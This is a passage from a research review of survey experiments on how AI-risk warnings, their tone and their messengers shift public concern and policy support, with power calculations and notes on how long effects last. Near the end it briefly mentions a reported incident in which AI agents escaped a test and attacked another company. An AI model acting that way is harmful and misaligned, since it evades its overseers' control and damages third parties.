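- The large house came as news to participants. Everybody knows that AI companies build AI, so a reader's opinion of a company head may already take it into account.

The results on reform suggest that, if people judge speakers by their present conduct, a company head who has visibly delayed a product on safety grounds should be more persuasive than one who gives the same warning while releasing everything on schedule. Former employees should also be more persuasive, because they have stopped doing the work they warn about. But switching to efficient light bulbs costs little, and readers may be less forgiving when a company advertises an equally cheap step.

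Researchers could test this by attributing the same warning to the same company head in three versions. In the first, his company has delayed a model for safety reasons. In the second, it has released a model despite its staff's objections. The third doesn't mention the company's conduct, which provides the neutral version that the climate experiment lacked. If conduct affects policy support as much as the scientist's house did, about 300 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two versions. If support in the neutral version fell halfway between them, detecting its difference from either one would take about 1,200 people per version.

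## Samples, size of effects and how long they last

In randomized experiments, messages about AI have typically moved support for policy by a little over 0.1 standard deviations (SD), a small effect, but larger than climate messages usually have. Nearly all the participants were Americans from opt-in panels who answered within minutes of reading. No study of AI warnings appears to have surveyed people again weeks later, and no study that varied the messenger was large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD. Most of the data also predate 2026, when AI incidents and developers' warnings became regular news.

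### Who took part

Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, comes closest so far to testing full-length catastrophe warnings. She reports randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. Every article explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

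In the control group, 2% gave AI the highest of seven ratings for existential risk, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it most, but chance could explain the differences among the three. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause the most, and it did not backfire on average. The experiment comes close to testing warnings that present a problem as both dire and solvable, as climate research suggests doing.

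Johanna asks readers to interpret the results with caution, because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the statistical methods. She also used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the texts could explain the results, as a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out.

The table compares her experiment with the other main studies, including those without a control group, such as the surveys in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*. A dash means the detail is unknown.

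| Study | Country and date | People | Recruitment | Control group | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | US, March 2020 | 1,936 | Random sample | Yes | – |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | US and Netherlands, December 2022 | 500 | Prolific | No | – |
| Existential Risk Observatory, second study | US, April 2023 | 350 | Prolific | No | – |
| YouGov, test of question wording | US, April 2023 | 1,000 | Opt-in panel | Yes | – |
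| AI Impacts | US, 2024 | about 570 | Positly | Text about music | – |
| Hoes and Gilardi | US and UK, February to June 2024 | 10,800 | Prolific | Yes | Yes |
| Georgia State | US, May 2024 | 3,165 | Opt-in panel matched to census | Yes | Yes |
| Johanna | US, about 2024 | 1,200 | – | Yes | – |
| Wilson | US, about 2025 | 100 | Prolific, friends and family | No | – |
| Brodeur and colleagues | US, 2025 | 2,142 | Prolific | Yes | Yes |
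| Trippenbach and colleagues | US, October 2025 | 1,063 | Five online panels | No | – |
| Hou and colleagues | US, January to May 2026 | 815 | Prolific | Neutral texts | – |
| Kestin and Soares | US, March 2026 | 89 | Audience at a talk | No | – |

Battiston and colleagues had the largest sample, 11,418 people in three countries, but their messages were about jobs. Among the studies in the table, only Bingaman and colleagues used a random sample of the population, and they tested a single sentence. A study's total sample can also be much larger than the group that read a particular warning. Only 97 of Hou and colleagues' 815 participants read about catastrophe, for example.

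Preregistration is useful even when researchers depart from the plan, because readers can see what changed. Brodeur and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who could not name the study's two subjects, AI and the environment. But people in the control group, who had read nothing, more often named employment as one of the subjects, so the rule would have removed more of them. The researchers relaxed the rule, which kept 111 more people, and published the results both ways. Most results were similar, but under the original rule the warnings no longer had a significant effect on support for subsidies or on what people expected AI to do to their own lives and work.

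### What opt-in panels can show

A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A panel like that is a poor guide to how many Americans worry about AI, but it may still accurately show how much a warning changes their answers, because the skew distorts the effect only if over-represented groups respond differently from everyone else.

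The size of the distortion depends on how skewed the panel is and how differently the groups respond. In the Observatory's first study, people with a bachelor's degree raised their estimates of the chance of extinction by about 3 points more than others did. Suppose that graduates' share of the panel was 20 percentage points too high. The average rise would then be too large by:

0.20 × 3 = 0.6 points

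That is less than a tenth of the 6.8-point rise the Observatory measured. The lack of a control group is a much bigger problem for that study.

Political scientists have tested whether results from opt-in panels carry over to the general population. Kevin Mullinix, Thomas Leeper and colleagues (2015) compared 20 experiments run on both a population sample and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found considerable similarity between the effects. Alexander Coppock (2019) reached the same conclusion from 15 replications. He argued that the results matched despite large differences between the samples because the messages affected most kinds of people in much the same way.

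These findings are reassuring, but none of the experiments tested AI warnings, and people on online panels may differ from the public in ways that matter especially for AI. In Brodeur and colleagues' control group, the typical participant used AI chatbots at least once or twice a week, 18% paid for one, and participants spent an average of 13 hours a week on Prolific. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, Chapman University's 2026 survey of fears found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. They might also respond less to a warning, or more, since they have seen what the systems can do. Brodeur and colleagues planned to compare heavy and light users but have not yet done so.

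All the studies in the table recruited participants in the United States, Britain or the Netherlands. Comparing American samples cannot show how people outside the United States would react.

### The effects on one scale

Dividing each effect by the standard deviation puts the experiments on a common scale. Few of the researchers published their standard deviations, so most of the figures below are estimates.

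| Message | Outcome | Effect (SD) | Source of the SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence on AI's dangers (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | −0.10 | Averages and significance tests |
| Extinction headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.1 to +0.3 | p-values and likely group sizes |
| Article on everyday harms (Georgia State) | Support for developing AI | −0.38 | p-values and group sizes |
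| Article on everyday harms (Georgia State) | Support for regulation | +0.12 | p-values and group sizes |
| Statement on job losses (Battiston and colleagues) | Demand for intervention | +0.14 | Share in favour in the control group |
| Warning about energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment | −0.49 | Standard errors and group sizes |
| Warning about energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on humanity | −0.18 | Standard errors and group sizes |
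| Warning about energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +0.11 | Standard errors and group sizes |
| Typical climate message | Beliefs | 0.1 or less | Climate megastudies |
| 97% consensus message | Support for public action | +0.02 | Published |

The range for Hoes and Gilardi is wide because the SD depends on how many people answered each version of a question. Four equal groups in June would have had 1,200 people each, but fewer would have answered each version if each person saw only one of the two answer scales. Johanna's experiment is missing because her summary gives no averages or SDs for risk ratings. If those ratings followed a bell curve and her fearful article had shifted everyone's equally, raising the share who gave the top rating from 2% to 9% would have taken a shift of about 0.7 SD, but ratings in the middle of the scale may have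 moved much less.

Like the Georgia State article, the energy warning had its largest effect when the question closely matched the text. Its effect on expectations for humanity was about a third as large as its effect on expectations for the environment. The three effects on policy support were all between 0.11 and 0.14 SD, although one message was about everyday harms, one about jobs and one about energy. Extinction warnings might have a similar effect, but none of these three experiments tested one.

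AI messages may do better than climate messages because people have had less time to form firm opinions of AI, which is how the Georgia State researchers explain their large effects. Another possible explanation is that small experiments tend to overestimate effects. With 400 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2/400), or about 0.07 SD, so a difference must reach about 0.14 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, every significant result in the right direction would be at least 2.8 times the true effect. Journals that prefer significant results would then publish mostly exaggerated ones. Voelkel and colleagues' climate megastudy avoided this problem.

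The before-and-after studies reported larger changes. Assuming an SD of 2.5 points, concern rose by about 0.3 to 0.6 SD in the Existential Risk Observatory's second study, though the articles and videos may not have caused all of that rise.

### How many people a messenger test needs

The number of people required for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two messengers follows from the standard error. With n people per messenger, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations. The true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that size, where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 provides the margin for 80% power. If d is the true difference in SDs, then:

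n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = about 15.7 / d²

| Difference between messengers | People per messenger | Total for two messengers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 780 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 12,560 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. A control group would increase the total further.

The bottom row is probably the most relevant to policy, because the AI messages above changed policy support by only 0.11 to 0.14 SD in total. Larger differences are possible, since giving the climate scientist a large house instead of a modest one reduced support for his policies by about 0.23 SD.

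Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 people per version, enough to detect a difference of about 0.19 SD or more between the scientist and the journalist. Averaging the messenger's effect across the good news and the warnings would lower that threshold to about 0.14 SD. YouGov had about 330 people per version of its question about a pause, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more.

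Gallegos and colleagues compared messages labeled as written by an AI or a human. Their test was more precise because they asked participants about each policy before and after the message. Their confidence interval implies that they could detect a difference as small as about 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, which is still more than a quarter of the average change in support.

Some experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 0.1 SD between messengers but did not vary the messenger. Battiston and colleagues had about 2,850 people per group if the groups were equal, which is enough to detect 0.07 SD. Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, with at most 1,200 per group, was slightly too small to detect 0.1 SD. None could reliably detect 0.05 SD.

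Researchers can use smaller samples if they also ask people's opinions beforehand and adjust for the answers. If answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the required sample shrinks to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of its original size, so detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 2,260 people per messenger instead of 6,280. Asking the first questions several days earlier would make it harder for participants to guess the study's purpose, but the correlation would probably be lower and some people would drop out.

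### How long the effects last

In the summary of its first study, the Existential Risk Observatory says that about half of such effects persist. It cites no source for this and did not test it, so the claim is an assumption about AI warnings.

The assumption that about half of an effect lasts is plausible for some kinds of message. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) gave people newspaper opinion pieces on various policies and found effects that lasted at least a month. But "about half" is vague without a length of time. If half of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded quickly and the rest stayed, 3.4 points would remain indefinitely. If the effect halved every month, less than 1 point would remain after three months.

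No other study of AI warnings appears to have measured how long the effects last. Existential Risk Observatory researchers acknowledged that their second study also covered only short-term effects, and Brodeur and colleagues left the question to future research. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments over four and a half months but excluded earlier participants from later ones. This kept the samples independent but meant that nobody who had read the February headlines answered questions again in June.

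The closest climate experiment gives reason to expect effects to fade. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2022) surveyed Americans in four waves, with about 2,900 people taking part in the last, and randomly varied which articles about climate change they read. Science coverage immediately made beliefs more accurate and raised support for government action, even among Republicans. Both effects faded over time. Reading sceptical opinion articles also weakened them, but reading coverage of the political conflict did not.

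A reader who sees a warning about AI will probably also see sceptical opinions, including claims that the risk of extinction is hype or a marketing ploy, and the order may matter. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2010) gave people competing messages about issues such as the Patriot Act, the US anti-terrorism law. Messages received together tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated them, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. People who thought carefully about the first message held on to their opinions better.

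Single-session experiments could overstate or understate the effect of warnings. A warning that has a strong effect today may have none after a rebuttal next week. But campaigners repeat their warnings, and a person who reads one every week might stay concerned even if each has only a brief effect. Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a warning and a positive sentence together, which tests only the effect of seeing both at once.

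The effect of the messenger may fade faster than the effect of the message. In Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, the advantage of trusted sources disappeared within a month. If people remember a warning about AI but forget whether a professor or a company head gave it, a difference between messengers measured minutes after reading would overstate the messenger's lasting effect.

Follow-up surveys need larger samples because the remaining effect is smaller. If half of the Georgia State article's 0.12 SD effect on support for regulation remained after a month, detecting it would take about 4,360 people per group. With 30% dropping out, researchers would have to start with about 6,230 per group, compared with the 877 people who read the risk article.

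### Guessing what the researchers want

Demand effects seem to be less of a problem in randomized online experiments than critics often assume. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the effects. Participants might already have guessed this, so the researchers also offered some of them money to answer as expected, but even that did not consistently produce larger effects.

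Brodeur and colleagues' results also suggest that readers did more than repeat what they had read. On a scale from −100 to +100, readers of the warnings gave average answers below −70 when asked what the text said about AI's impact on the environment, but their own views averaged about −21. They clearly understood the claim and only partly accepted it, although a wish to please the researchers could still have contributed to the change in their views.

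This evidence is less reassuring for before-and-after studies. Participants in Mummolo and Peterson's experiments mostly had to imagine how other groups' texts differed from theirs, whereas someone who answers a question, reads an article on AI extinction and is then asked the same question again can easily guess why.

### A public that has already heard the warnings

Only two of the studies in the table collected data in 2026, and both had finished by May, before the attack on Hugging Face and the developers' calls for a slowdown. In a later Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight (Reuters, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, 2026). Most participants in a new test of a developer's warning would therefore have already heard one.

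The same poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. Only 11% thought the effect was positive. The three-point rise since August could be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error for a difference between two polls of this size is nearly 4 points. Concern was already high in the spring, when Chapman University collected its data. Marketplace reports that fears of AI entered Chapman's top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process third and harm to the economy seventh.

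The number of people who think of AI as an extinction risk has grown much more. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share who name AI or something similar when asked for three possible causes of human extinction:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
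| After the summer of 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory does not consider 34% very meaningful by itself, because the method is rough and some participants don't take the questions seriously. With 300 people per survey, the latest rise of 10 points has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17, so awareness probably increased. The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that the rise is speeding up, but the intervals are too wide to establish that.

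Opinions on slowing AI down may have changed less than awareness. In the September 2026 poll, 55% thought slowing development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, so 81% of those who took a side were in favour. YouGov's polls in April 2023 gave 72% to 84% for a six-month pause, depending on the date and wording. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the results suggest that support for slowing down was already high before most people connected AI with extinction.

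Greater familiarity with AI risk could make the next warning less effective. At the Harvard talk, people who had heard a little, a moderate amount or a great deal about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12, 10 and 3 points, respectively. If each group responded as it did at Harvard, an audience in which 60% had heard a little, 30% a moderate amount and 10% a great deal would raise its estimates by an average of 10.5 points. With shares of 20%, 40% and 40%, the average rise would be 7.6 points. This only illustrates how pretreatment could work, since nobody randomly assigned familiarity.

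AI experts are another group with heavy prior exposure to AI risk warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read material on AI safety, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Warnings might also work better now. The idea that AI agents could escape a test and attack another company is easier to believe after it has happened, and Engagious found that an account of the incident persuaded many people who had not heard of it. People who have followed the calls for a slowdown may still know few details, so a specific warning could tell them something new.

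An experiment in 2026 could find a smaller effect even if warnings work. Both groups would already have spent months hearing about AI incidents, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more warning. If the earlier warnings had persuaded many people, concern would be high in both groups and the difference between them could be small.

Researchers could test whether effects have changed by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's June 2024 experiment with the same headlines and questions. They would also need to compare the control groups' answers to see whether the baseline had moved. Because the 2024 experiment had at most 1,200 people per group, even a very large new sample could reliably detect a change in the effect only if it were about 0.11 SD or larger.
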